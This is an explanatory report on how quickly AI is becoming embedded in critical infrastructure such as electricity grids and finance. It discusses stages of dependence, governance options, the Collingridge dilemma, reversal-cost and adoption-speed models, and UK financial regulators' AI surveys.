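# How Fast AI Is Becoming Embedded in Critical Infrastructure, and Forecasts of When Governance Options Close

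## What it means for AI to be embedded, and for a governance option to close

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy. Governments differ on which sectors it includes. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) counts eleven under a 2022 European Union directive, including health, drinking water, food and space. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the United States' list of sixteen. The American definition dates back to the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 (ARI, *The Invisible Backbone*, 2026). Forecasts of dependence on AI mainly concern energy, finance, transport and government services.

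Operators in some of these sectors have used AI to scan security logs for anomalies since the 1990s, as Crichton and colleagues point out. Analysts now worry about how much operators rely on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that American operators increasingly rely on AI for core operations, and that remedies have to come before reversing course becomes prohibitively costly. Some analysts go further and conclude that rules can still shape the outcome for only a few more years. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "embedded" means and on which governance options close.

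### Four stages of embedding

Embedding is the process by which an operator moves from trying an AI system to being unable to run a core function normally without it. Electricity demand forecasting, one of the uses that Crichton and colleagues list, can illustrate this. A grid operator has to match generation to consumption from moment to moment, so it schedules power stations in advance using a demand forecast and pays for reserve plants to stand by in case the forecast is wrong. Suppose an operator has long used a statistical model, corrected by a few experienced forecasters, and now buys an AI system to forecast demand.

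In stage one, the AI advises staff. Its forecast appears on a second screen, and the forecasters compare it with their own and use it when they choose. If the operator switches it off, work continues as before.

Stage two begins when the operator reorganises work around the system. The AI forecast has proved more accurate, so the operator feeds it straight into the scheduling software, revises the schedule more often than people could by hand, and holds less reserve because the errors are smaller. Other programs start using the forecast too. The old model still runs and the people who understand it still work there, but going back to it means rewriting procedures and paying for more reserve.

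In stage three, fallback capacity shrinks. Fallback capacity is the staff, skills and equipment that let an operator keep running when the AI system is off. Two of the forecasters retire and the operator does not replace them. Nobody updates the statistical model to account for rooftop solar panels or electric cars, because nobody uses it. On an ordinary day the control room looks the same as in stage two, so the change is hard to see from outside and quite possibly from inside.

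By stage four the function cannot run without the AI. If the AI develops a fault or the vendor withdraws it, the operator cannot produce a schedule it trusts in time. The operator can then run the grid very cautiously, at great expense, or risk cutting customers off.

Operators will skip stages and sometimes go back one, since a company can always hire forecasters again. The stages matter because each raises the reversal cost, meaning the money, time and disruption needed to remove or replace an embedded system. Stage three is the least visible and probably the most important. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and allied agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operational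 technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and signals, but staff at a forecasting desk can lose skills in the same way. The agencies want operators to keep failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance thresholds below which the non-AI system takes over. The warning doesn't include an estimate of how quickly skills are lost, and anyone forecasting when governance options close most needs to know how long stage three lasts.

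### Use, core use and dependence

The adoption rate is the share of organisations that report any use of AI, so it includes a grid operator whose personnel office drafts letters with a chatbot. If the operator's control room also consults an AI forecast of electricity demand, the operator uses AI in a core function. It depends on AI only if it could not run the grid normally with that forecast switched off. Forecasters often move from use to dependence without addressing the difference.

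Confusing adoption with dependence can mislead in both directions. Someone who reads a high adoption rate as dependence will put the date when a governance option closes too early. But the adoption rate stops rising once nearly everybody has tried the technology, and anyone who watches only that rate will miss that dependence can keep deepening for years afterward.

Counting use cases, the distinct applications of AI within an organisation, gets only slightly closer to measuring dependence. Crichton and colleagues mention guidelines from the Department of Homeland Security that sort more than 150 use cases across the sixteen sectors into ten categories. Such a count does not show how many operators run each application or what they would do without it. Crichton and colleagues also could not always tell from the material they reviewed whether operators had deployed an application, were considering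 it, or might find it feasible only in the long term. Some surveys ask firms to rate a use case's materiality, meaning how much it matters to their business, solvency or customers. This rating is a better guide to core use, but it still does not measure dependence, because a firm can rate a system as vital and have a good manual alternative.

The type of AI also matters. According to CISA, predictive models typically run in the layers of a plant nearest the machinery, while large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, typically run in the business offices. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. A jump in chatbot use can therefore raise the adoption rate considerably without any increase in the AI used in operational technology. The adoption rate can also understate AI's presence. CISA notes that some control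 devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may have AI in its plant without having decided to adopt it.

### Advice and action

Whether an AI system advises or acts is separate from how much an operator depends on it. Advisory AI makes recommendations that a person can accept or reject, while acting AI changes equipment settings or moves money without prior human approval. CISA urges caution with active systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

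Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish types of oversight mainly by whether the AI needs a person's approval to act. Under human-in-the-loop oversight it does, as when bank software flags a suspicious payment for a clerk to stop. Under human-on-the-loop oversight the system acts by itself, but a person can interrupt or override it, as when the software blocks the payment itself. They also describe a strategic mode, in which people set goals and limits and the AI works within them, and full automation within preset safety constraints. Their example of the last is balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for people to take part. Regulators could never have required human approval of each action for a function like that, however early they acted.

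AI that only gives advice can still be deeply embedded and pose risks. At stage four, the demand forecast may still be officially advisory, with a duty manager signing every schedule, but the signature is a weak check if the manager has no second forecast to compare it with. By contrast, an AI controller that adjusts a valve every second may be easy to remove if the conventional controller is still installed and working.

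### Five governance options

A governance option is a specific action an authority could take on a system. Five options matter most for infrastructure, and the grid operator's forecast shows how each would work.

| Option | Applied to the demand forecast | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The regulator must approve the system before the operator schedules power stations with it | The system goes live; a later rule catches only new systems and major updates |
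| Design requirements | The developer must build in logs, a human override and limits the model cannot exceed | Designs settle, and refitting installed systems becomes expensive |
| Purchasing conditions | The contract must let the operator disable the AI and run without the vendor's cloud | The operator signs; the chance returns at renewal if another vendor exists |
| Mandatory fallback | The operator must maintain a second forecasting method and people who can run it | Experienced staff leave and the old model goes out of date |
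| Removal | The authority orders the system out | The reversal cost passes what the authority will accept |

The governance window is the period in which an authority can still use a given option at a cost it would accept. Whether an option has closed is therefore partly a political matter. A legislature can still order removal at stage four, but removal will be expensive. A ministry that refuses to fund a second forecasting desk in a quiet year may willingly fund it after a blackout, even though the technology has not changed.

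European law already uses the approval and design options for some AI in critical infrastructure. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, the EU's AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property, so a system that forecasts demand may or may not be covered. Covered systems must meet conformity and documentation requirements, some of them before use, and must be designed so that people can oversee them, though the Act does not forbid full automation.

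CISA's guidance is most useful on purchasing and fallback. It advises operators to specify in contracts when they can disable AI features, and to ask vendors whether a product can run on-site without continuous cloud access. All of this is voluntary. An option that authorities have only recommended is still open, but it becomes harder to adopt with every contract that operators sign without such a clause.

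The options also affect one another. Requiring a fallback at stage two means continuing to pay existing staff, while requiring it at stage four means recruiting and training a team for work that nobody has done in years. The fallback keeps removal affordable, so when it lapses, the option of removal starts to close too. A single forecasting system therefore has several closing dates, and an estimate that gives only one should specify which option it refers to.

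### The Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

The standard source for the idea that the chance to control a technology shrinks over time is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes its central passages. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. At first a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its social harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

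Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but no one could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later, when these effects were obvious, they were very hard to change. He called the early difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the later one the control horn.

Change becomes harder as technologies become interdependent, because altering one means altering many. At stage two, the AI forecast is already tied to the scheduling software and the policy on reserves. Knowledge comes late because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. That same process makes any harm harder to undo.

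*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Because he considered prediction hopeless, he worked on the control side of the dilemma and recommended decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he advised keeping several technical options open, and choosing those with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He distrusted large units with long lead times and specialised infrastructure. For the grid operator, this advice amounts to renting the AI forecast before rebuilding the control room around it, and keeping the old model up to date.

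Collingridge also described a mistake in energy planning that may never be discovered, which he called the hedging circle. Planners overestimate demand and build enough supply to meet their forecast. Consumers then use more energy, which makes the forecast seem correct. The hedging circle concerns growth over years, not the next day's load, but it is a reason not to assume that experience will always expose a bad forecast.

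Croy found a flaw in the remedy. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend if nobody can predict the harms. In 1908, the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars was as unforeseeable as the pollution itself. Croy thought that people can foresee a technology's consequences to varying degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

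AI in infrastructure looks more like the electric car. CISA has already identified risks such as drift (a model losing accuracy as conditions move away from its training data), false alarms that distract operators, and the erosion of manual skills. Not knowing the risks is therefore a weaker excuse for waiting than the dilemma implies. Croy's question about price is harder to resolve, because an operator that does not know how often the AI will fail cannot work out how many forecasters to keep.

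Economists describe the control horn in terms of path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, and so affect where a system ends up. Lock-in is the severe case, in which users stay with a technology although a better one exists because switching is too difficult. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that technological systems and governing institutions together hold back carbon-saving technologies despite their apparent advantages. The grid operator would face something similar if its regulator rewrote reliability standards to require accuracy that only AI forecasts achieve. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, includes both lock-in and organised opposition among the mechanisms that will shape the spread of AI, and expects that some trajectories may branch or reverse.

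### The three inputs of a closing date

Any estimate of when an option closes depends on three inputs, even if its author doesn't state them. One is the speed of embedding, meaning how fast operators move through the four stages. Analysts often approximate it with a diffusion curve, the S-shaped path that a technology's share of users often follows over time. Because the curve counts only users, it gives little information about stages three and four. Other analysts start from what AI can do and add an integration lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and operators relying on it for that task. Readers can score a forecast of embedding only if it includes a resolution criterion, a test stated in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. "AI is deeply embedded in the grid" is too vague to serve as one, but "the operator cannot schedule a day's generation with the AI off"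 would work.

The second input is the cost of reversal. An analyst needs to know how steeply this cost rises from stage to stage, and the most that the authority in question would be willing to pay or to impose on operators.

The third is the speed of rule-making. Legal scholars speak of a pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The time needed to make a rule moves the closing date earlier by the same amount. In a hypothetical case where removal would become unaffordable in six years and a binding rule takes four years to make, the authority has two years to start.

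## How estimates of a closing date are calculated

Some analysts warn that a governance window is closing without giving a date, while others give figures to the nearest half-year. Estimates of roughly three to seven years recur, but no single study appears to derive that range. People arrive at it in different ways, and some of the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

Pendleton and colleagues warn in the preface to their December 2026 publication that their remedies are time sensitive and that "the window of time is limited", but they name no year there. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course, which is the loss of fallback capacity at stage three. They also think the AI build-out has enough momentum, for now, to bear the burden of resilience measures. If so, the window could close because the boom ends, even while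 AI is still cheap to remove.

One warning that the window is closing uses the internet as a precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and are still struggling with cyber threats thirty years later. This supports the claim that late repairs are hard, but it's less useful for estimating when a window will close, because it suggests that fixing the problem became harder but never quite impossible. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* gives a similar warning, based on scenarios in which technology changes rapidly while regulatory processes take years.

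### The Longterm Wiki's estimates

The Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI and the long-term future, gives a central estimate of 4.5 years to a "major threshold", with a range of 2 to 10 years. It puts the chance that reversal will be infeasible by 2035 at 25%, and elsewhere gives a range of 5 to 15 years for dependence in infrastructure.

Language models write all of the wiki's pages, and its creator warns that a percentage without a citation may well be a model's guess. By the wiki's own account, the parameters of its reversal-cost model are not grounded in data on AI. Its figures show how someone might put such an estimate together, but they are very weak evidence about when any governance option will close.

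The figures are also hard to reconcile. An annual chance of closure compounds. If an option has a 10% chance of closing each year, the chance that it has closed after two years is 19%, because the second year's 10% applies only to the 90% chance that it is still open. A 25% chance over the nine years to the end of 2035 therefore implies about 3% a year. If the 4.5-year estimate is a median and the annual chance is constant, that chance is about 14%, which compounds to 75% over the same nine years. The two estimates can both be right only if the "major threshold" is much milder than reversal becoming infeasible, such as the point where removal first becomes expensive.

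The wiki put the closure of the window for shaping safety culture inside AI laboratories at 80% by 2026, a date that has already arrived. Nobody can score that forecast, because it has no resolution criterion. A usable version might have predicted whether at least three of five named laboratories would still publish safety tests before each major release. This would measure only part of a safety culture, but people who had disagreed about the outlook could agree afterwards on what had happened.

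### A model of rising removal costs

The wiki's model of reversal has three components: a base cost, exponential growth of 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and a multiplier for dependence. A reconstruction of the formula from those components is:

C(t) = C₀ × e^(gt) × M

C(t) is the cost of removing the system after t years, C₀ is the cost at the start, g is the growth rate, and M is the multiplier, which is larger for operators that depend more on the system. The cost compounds continuously, so a growth rate of 0.1 raises it by about 11% a year and a rate of 0.5 by about 65%.

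To calculate a closing date from this, an analyst also needs the highest cost that the authority would accept. Suppose that removing the grid operator's AI demand forecast would cost $2 million today and the regulator would impose a cost of at most $10 million. Without the multiplier, the option of removal closes when the cost reaches five times its starting value. Solving e^(gt) = 5 gives t = ln 5 / g. At a growth rate of 0.5 the option closes after 3.2 years, at 0.23 after 7.0 years, and at 0.1 after 16 years.

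A range of three to seven years can therefore come straight out of this formula, given a fivefold limit and growth rates from about 0.54 down to 0.23. Other limits are just as easy to defend, and they move the date a good deal:

| Cost at which removal closes | Growth 0.1 a year | Growth 0.23 a year | Growth 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting cost | 6.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.4 years |
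| 5 times | 16.1 years | 7.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 23.0 years | 10.0 years | 4.6 years |

If a binding rule again takes four years to make, a regulator facing a fivefold limit and growth of 0.5 would have to start work on the rule before the system goes live. With growth of 0.23, it could start up to three years after the system goes live, and with growth of 0.1, up to twelve.

The same wiki page also gives a cost increase of "2-5x" for each year of delay, which contradicts its growth rates. Doubling every year corresponds to a rate of 0.69, which is above the top of the stated range, and a fivefold annual increase corresponds to 1.61. At these higher rates, removal would reach five times its starting cost in 1 to 2.3 years. After five years, removal would be about 12 times as expensive at a growth rate of 0.5, 32 times as expensive if the cost doubled every year, and 3,125 times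 as expensive if it rose fivefold every year.

The gap would narrow if the multiplier grew as the operator became more dependent, but the multiplier would have to grow implausibly fast. With g at 0.5, it would need to rise by 21% a year to produce an annual doubling. To produce a fivefold annual increase, it would need to roughly triple every year, reaching about 250 after five years. More likely, nobody checked the two figures against each other.

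Even with consistent numbers, there are reasons to doubt the exponential shape. The demand forecast becomes harder to remove in steps, such as when the last person who understood the old model retires. The cost can also fall, for example when a contract comes up for renewal, or when the scheduling software needs replacing anyway and the operator can redesign it to accept forecasts from several suppliers. The limit also matters more as a dollar amount than as a multiple of the initial cost. A cheap tool could become ten times as expensive to remove and still be affordable to replace, while a national payments system might be too costly to remove on its first day in full service. Records of what governments and companies have paid to remove embedded suppliers are a better guide than any assumed rate.

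### When waiting is worth the lost benefits

The reversal-cost formula leaves out what society gains from the technology in the meantime and what it learns about the risks, both of which a regulator would want to know. Economists have modelled both. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but may cause harm that some users cannot undo.

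The model economy has many sectors, which all start with an old, safe technology. Each can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a "disaster" arrives at a random time, and every sector using the technology begins to suffer damage. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. The damage grows with the technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

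A planner who cares about the whole of society starts with a belief μ that a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes the planner more optimistic. In the model, the odds of a disaster fall at the rate λ, which is also the rate at which a disaster would arrive if the technology were harmful. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

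The left side is this year's gain. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster now (μλ) times the chance that the sector is then stuck (η) times the loss from being stuck. That last loss is the output of the old technology, which the sector can no longer return to, plus the damage δ from the new one minus what it still produces. Both parts continue indefinitely, so the formula discounts each at the rate ρ minus that technology's growth rate, g_O or g_N.

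Early on, the gain from the new technology is small and the fear of disaster is large, so few or no sectors should adopt it. Over time, the gain grows and the fear recedes. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest, and under fairly weak conditions it should speed up later.

Less intuitively, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly when its potential damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%. At that rate, a permanent stream of damage is worth about 71 times its first year's amount if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The value of the benefits rises in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, whereas getting stuck with a harmful technology brings the whole stream of damage. If the damage is small compared with the sector's output, faster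 growth instead favours faster adoption.

For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, an average wait of 20 years before the harm appears, and a 50% chance that a sector using it gets stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With 2.6% growth, full adoption should take about 40 years; with 3.8% growth, it should take almost 60.

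Solving the equations at intermediate dates shows how adoption progresses. In the slower-growth case, the first sector should adopt the technology after about 18 years. About 29% of sectors should be using it after 30 years and 78% after 40. In the faster-growth case, adoption starts sooner, after about nine years, but reaches only 30% of sectors by year 40.

The dates depend heavily on guessed inputs. Halving the initial chance of harm from 20% to 10% brings full adoption in the slower-growth case forward from about 43 years to 32, and doubling it to 40% pushes adoption back to 57. Acemoglu and Lensman based the 20% on a survey in which AI experts gave a median of about 10% for existential risk, which they doubled to cover lesser harms. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the parameters, so 40 years is not a recommended timetable for the electricity grid.

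Their comparison between society's interests and those of firms holds up better. A company that bears only part of the damage adopts too early. In one example, each firm's loss is the square root of society's loss, and about 92% of sectors would have adopted the technology after 30 years, although 29% would be best for society. Blackouts fit this pattern because they usually cost customers far more than they cost the utility.

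A tax on using the technology can slow firms down, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt it. The most dangerous sectors will still adopt first if their firms bear the least of the damage. For that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while barring high-risk ones from using the technology until a set time. They see the European Union's separate treatment of high-risk uses, including the operation of critical infrastructure, as consistent with this approach.

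### When people learn only from use

In that model, society learns about harm simply because time passes. The planner could keep every power company on the old technology for ten years and still learn as much as if all of them had switched. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models learning about AI's harms as learning by doing. The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI, from none to all of it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so 40% adoption gives a 40% chance of discovery. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that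 AI is safe, and this increase in confidence is larger when adoption is higher.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI does damage of 3, and that the planner counts second-period results at 90% of their value. Adoption without any learning is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one in three. An optimistic planner puts it at 25% and a pessimistic one at 35%. In the laboratory cases, tests have an 80% chance of detecting harm before the second period. The table shows how much each planner should adopt in the first period, calculated from Gans's payoff equations. (Two of the solved formulas in the January 2024 version appear to contain misprints, so the figures do not use them.)

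| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Optimist (25% chance of harm) | Pessimist (35% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 78% | 46% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

The main disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is in the pessimist's column. This planner expects AI to do more harm than good, yet should adopt it fully if adoption is reversible and use is the only way to learn whether AI is safe. The expected loss in the first period is 0.05, but there is a 65% chance that AI turns out to be safe and brings the full benefit in the second. If it turns out to be harmful, the planner stops using it. Even if adoption is irreversible, some early use is worth the risk. When learning happens in the laboratory instead, the pessimist should wait, and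 so should the optimist if adoption is irreversible.

The dispute over whether slower adoption is better is about how people discover harm and whether they can act on what they find. Gans thinks learning from laboratory tests works when test conditions resemble real use, as with drugs and building codes. It works less well when AI changes how people behave, because a test can detect a direct effect but miss how people then adjust.

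The demand forecast involves both sorts of learning. An operator can test the model's accuracy against past weather and consumption without relying on it. The operator cannot use past data to test whether its forecasters will lose their skills, or whether dozens of operators using the same model will all hold too little reserve on the same cold evening. The Collingridge dilemma applies here because those harms appear only once the model is widely used, when removing it has also become expensive.

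Gans's model can also be used to estimate how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable, a question Croy raised. In the worked example, the pessimist's expected payoff is 0.54 if adoption is reversible and 0.09 if it isn't. The difference of 0.45, nearly half of one period's full benefit, is the most the planner should pay to keep adoption reversible (0.43 for the optimist). A rule requiring operators to maintain a fallback would be worthwhile if it cost no more than that, and it would also justify faster adoption. The numbers are invented, but a regulator could use its own estimates in the same calculation.

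Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* takes a similar view, recommending small-scale experiments while damage is still containable rather than a pause in development. For infrastructure, this probably means staying longer in stage one. On Gans's assumption, however, a small trial reveals less. A trial at one utility could find a fault in the software but miss the danger of many utilities making the same error at once.

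### Limiting the speed of adoption

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a single model in which a firm learns about a technology both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. Learning some things takes both scale and time, as with a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to expand because it ignores some of the harm to others or captures an outsized share of the gains.

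The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a cap at the scale it would choose if it were running the technology itself with only its own information. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap. As evidence arrives, the regulator decides how far to raise the cap.

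Much of the proof depends on how to interpret a firm's choice to go slower than the cap allows. Because the firm is inclined to go too fast, this choice suggests that it has seen a reason for caution, and it leaves society at least as well off as if the firm had moved at the limit. The regulator therefore doesn't need to extract the firm's private knowledge or push it to go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly serve it better from then on.

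On the electricity grid, such a rule might let operators schedule 10% of generation using AI forecasts alone, and raise the share once the forecasts had proved reliable through a hard winter. The rule would probably be difficult to administer, because the regulator would have to measure reliance on AI, which surveys of AI use rarely do, and would need the legal power to change the cap quickly. The model assumes that the regulator can do both.

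### Why the models do not give a date

None of these economic models gives a calendar date for when a governance option closes. Gans's model has two periods of unspecified length. Acemoglu and Lensman measure time in years, but their curves show how fast adoption should proceed under assumed risks, and the curves start when the new technology is just as good as the old one. A fixed date would defeat the purpose of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, because the right cap depends on evidence that nobody has yet.

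A more basic reason is that the planner in these models never runs out of time to act. Rules take effect at once, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance that a sector is stuck after a disaster doesn't depend on how long it has used the technology. But an operator that has moved from stage one to stage four over fifteen years is in a very different position from one that adopted the technology last month. To produce a closing date, the model would need a chance of getting stuck that rises with the length of use, and a delay between deciding on a rule and enforcing it.

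The reversal-cost formula includes the rising cost of removal but not learning about the danger. Combining the illustrative numbers from both models gives a rough comparison. If the cost of removal grows at 0.23 a year, it reaches five times its starting value after seven years. Over the same seven years without a disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 20% to 15%. By then, an authority in that position could no longer afford removal and would know little more about the danger than it did at the start. It would have had to decide whether to require a fallback well before that point.

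## Surveys that ask firms what they use and what they expect to use

The simplest way to estimate how quickly AI is being embedded is to ask operators what they use now and what they plan to use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together regulate most of British finance, have done this four times since 2019. In the first three surveys, they also asked firms to look three years ahead. That is the short end of the three-to-seven-year range, and enough time has passed to compare some of those expectations with what happened.

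Firms have so far been about right on whether they would use AI, but their expectations of how much they would use are almost impossible to check. The surveys cover only indirectly whether firms could manage without AI, which matters most for estimating when governance options close.

### Four surveys of British finance

The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) draws on 106 responses to a survey that two regulators sent to almost 300 firms. The questions covered machine learning, in which software learns from data to recognise patterns and make predictions. Two-thirds of respondents already used it in some form. The median firm had live applications in two business areas and expected that number to more than double within three years.

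The next survey, reported in the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), was smaller. It went to 168 firms, and 71 replied. The Bank got answers from 70% of the firms it approached, and the FCA from 21%. Of the firms that replied, 72% were using or developing machine learning. They expected the median number of machine learning applications to rise 3.5-fold over three years.

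The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed firms about AI, widening the regulators' earlier focus on machine learning. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Firms expected the median number of use cases to grow from 9 to 21 over the same period.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of them to the full questionnaire, and that 86% of the 196 used AI. Much of the new material is about AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with some independence.

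| Survey | Responses | Firms using AI | What the regulators counted | What firms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | 67% | Business areas using machine learning | Median to rise from 2 to more than 4 in three years |
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | Machine-learning applications | Median to rise 3.5 times in three years |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | AI use cases | Median to rise from 9 to 21 in three years |
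| 2026 | 196 | 86% | AI systems | Firms with AI agents to rise from 80% to 94% in one year |

### Adoption came slightly ahead of schedule

The 2024 report splits the 72% from 2022 into 58% of firms that were using the technology and 14% that planned to. If every firm that planned to use it had done so, no user had stopped and no other firm had started, 72% would have been using it by 2025. The regulators found that 75% already were in 2024. The same calculation with the 2024 figures gives 85% by 2027, and the regulators found that 86% were already using it in 2026.

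Two correct forecasts out of two is a decent record, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. In a sample of 71, the 14% with plans amounts to ten firms. The 2022 report describes the whole 72% as "using or developing" machine learning, so those ten were probably already building something. It is much easier for a firm to predict whether it will finish a project it has started than to predict when it will come to depend on AI.

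The gaps between the forecasts and the results are also too small to be reliable with samples of this size. If the 118 firms in 2024 had been a random sample, the 75% would have a margin of error of about eight points. The true figure could then have been as low as 67%, in which case the 2022 forecast would not yet have come true. The 86% in 2026 beat the forecast by one point, but its margin of error would be about five points.

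The samples also weren't random. The Bank of England warned in 2022 that its respondents leaned towards larger firms, that no small fintech firms or start-ups had replied, and that firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to answer. Of the 168 firms approached, 41 reported using it and 97 did not reply, so the share among all 168 could have been anywhere from 24% to 82%. The 2026 survey was open to all firms, and in July the lawyer Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, relayed an invitation to complete it by the end of the month. Firms with an AI programme to describe had more reason to respond.

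The adoption rate also depends on which firms respond. In 2024, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks used AI, and these two groups made up 37 of the 118 respondents. The rate among the other respondents works out at about 66%. The overall rate would have been 80% if insurers and international banks had made up half the sample, and 70% if they had made up 15%. A change in who answers can therefore move the adoption rate by as much as two years of apparent growth, even if no firm changes what it does.

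The share of firms using machine learning appears to drop from 67% in 2019 to 58% in 2022, even though firms were reporting more applications at later stages of deployment. The 2019 respondents may have interpreted "use" more loosely, or they may have been keener on the technology. A real decline in use seems the least likely explanation.

The 75% may also include uses of AI that respondents did not have in mind when they described their plans in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven weeks after the 2022 report came out, and by 2024 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots, made up 17% of use cases. A firm that had no use for machine learning in 2022 could have counted as an AI user two years later because it had given its lawyers a text generator.

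The rise from 58% to 86% in four years is too large to be explained by chance alone, and it fits what else is known about the period. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between 2024 and 2026, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The growth is probably real, but it is much less certain that firms forecast it accurately.

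The regulators could settle this by following individual firms. They publish only anonymous totals, but presumably they know which firms said in 2024 that they planned to start using AI by 2027. Checking what those firms had done by the deadline would avoid the problem of changing samples. It would also show whether firms that plan to adopt AI do so early, late or not at all, which anyone forecasting from such plans needs to know.

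### Why the counts are so hard to score

The number of uses within a firm should be somewhat more informative than the share of firms with any, but the regulators have counted something different in each survey. A bank might use one piece of software to catch card fraud and another to catch transfer fraud, both within its payments business. In 2019 this counted as one business area. In 2022 it could have been two applications, because the regulators asked firms to count applications separately if they served different purposes or had significantly different components. The 2024 survey counted use cases, and the bank might have reported only one, fraud detection. In 2026 it would probably have reported two AI systems.

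We can't tell whether the 2019 forecast came true, because the median firm expected to go from two business areas to more than four by 2022, but by then the regulators were counting applications instead. The 2022 forecast has the same problem and is also ambiguous. An increase "by over 3.5 times" could mean that the new number of applications is over 3.5 times the old one, or that the firm adds over 3.5 times as many as it has, for a total of over 4.5 times the old number.

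When sectors differ, a survey's overall median can also grow faster than the median of its most active sector. In 2022, insurers expected the largest absolute increase, but their median was expected to grow about 2.6 times (a 163% rise), compared with 3.5 times for the whole sample. This can happen because the overall median depends on the firms in the middle of the ranking, so it can rise sharply if a few of them plan to expand quickly.

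In 2024, 56% of firms using AI had ten or fewer use cases, and firms expected this share to fall to 31% in three years. A steady decline would have brought it to about 39% by 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that almost half of firms had ten or fewer AI systems. This is only a rough check, but if a use case and a system are about the same thing, firms have expanded their use of AI more slowly than they expected.

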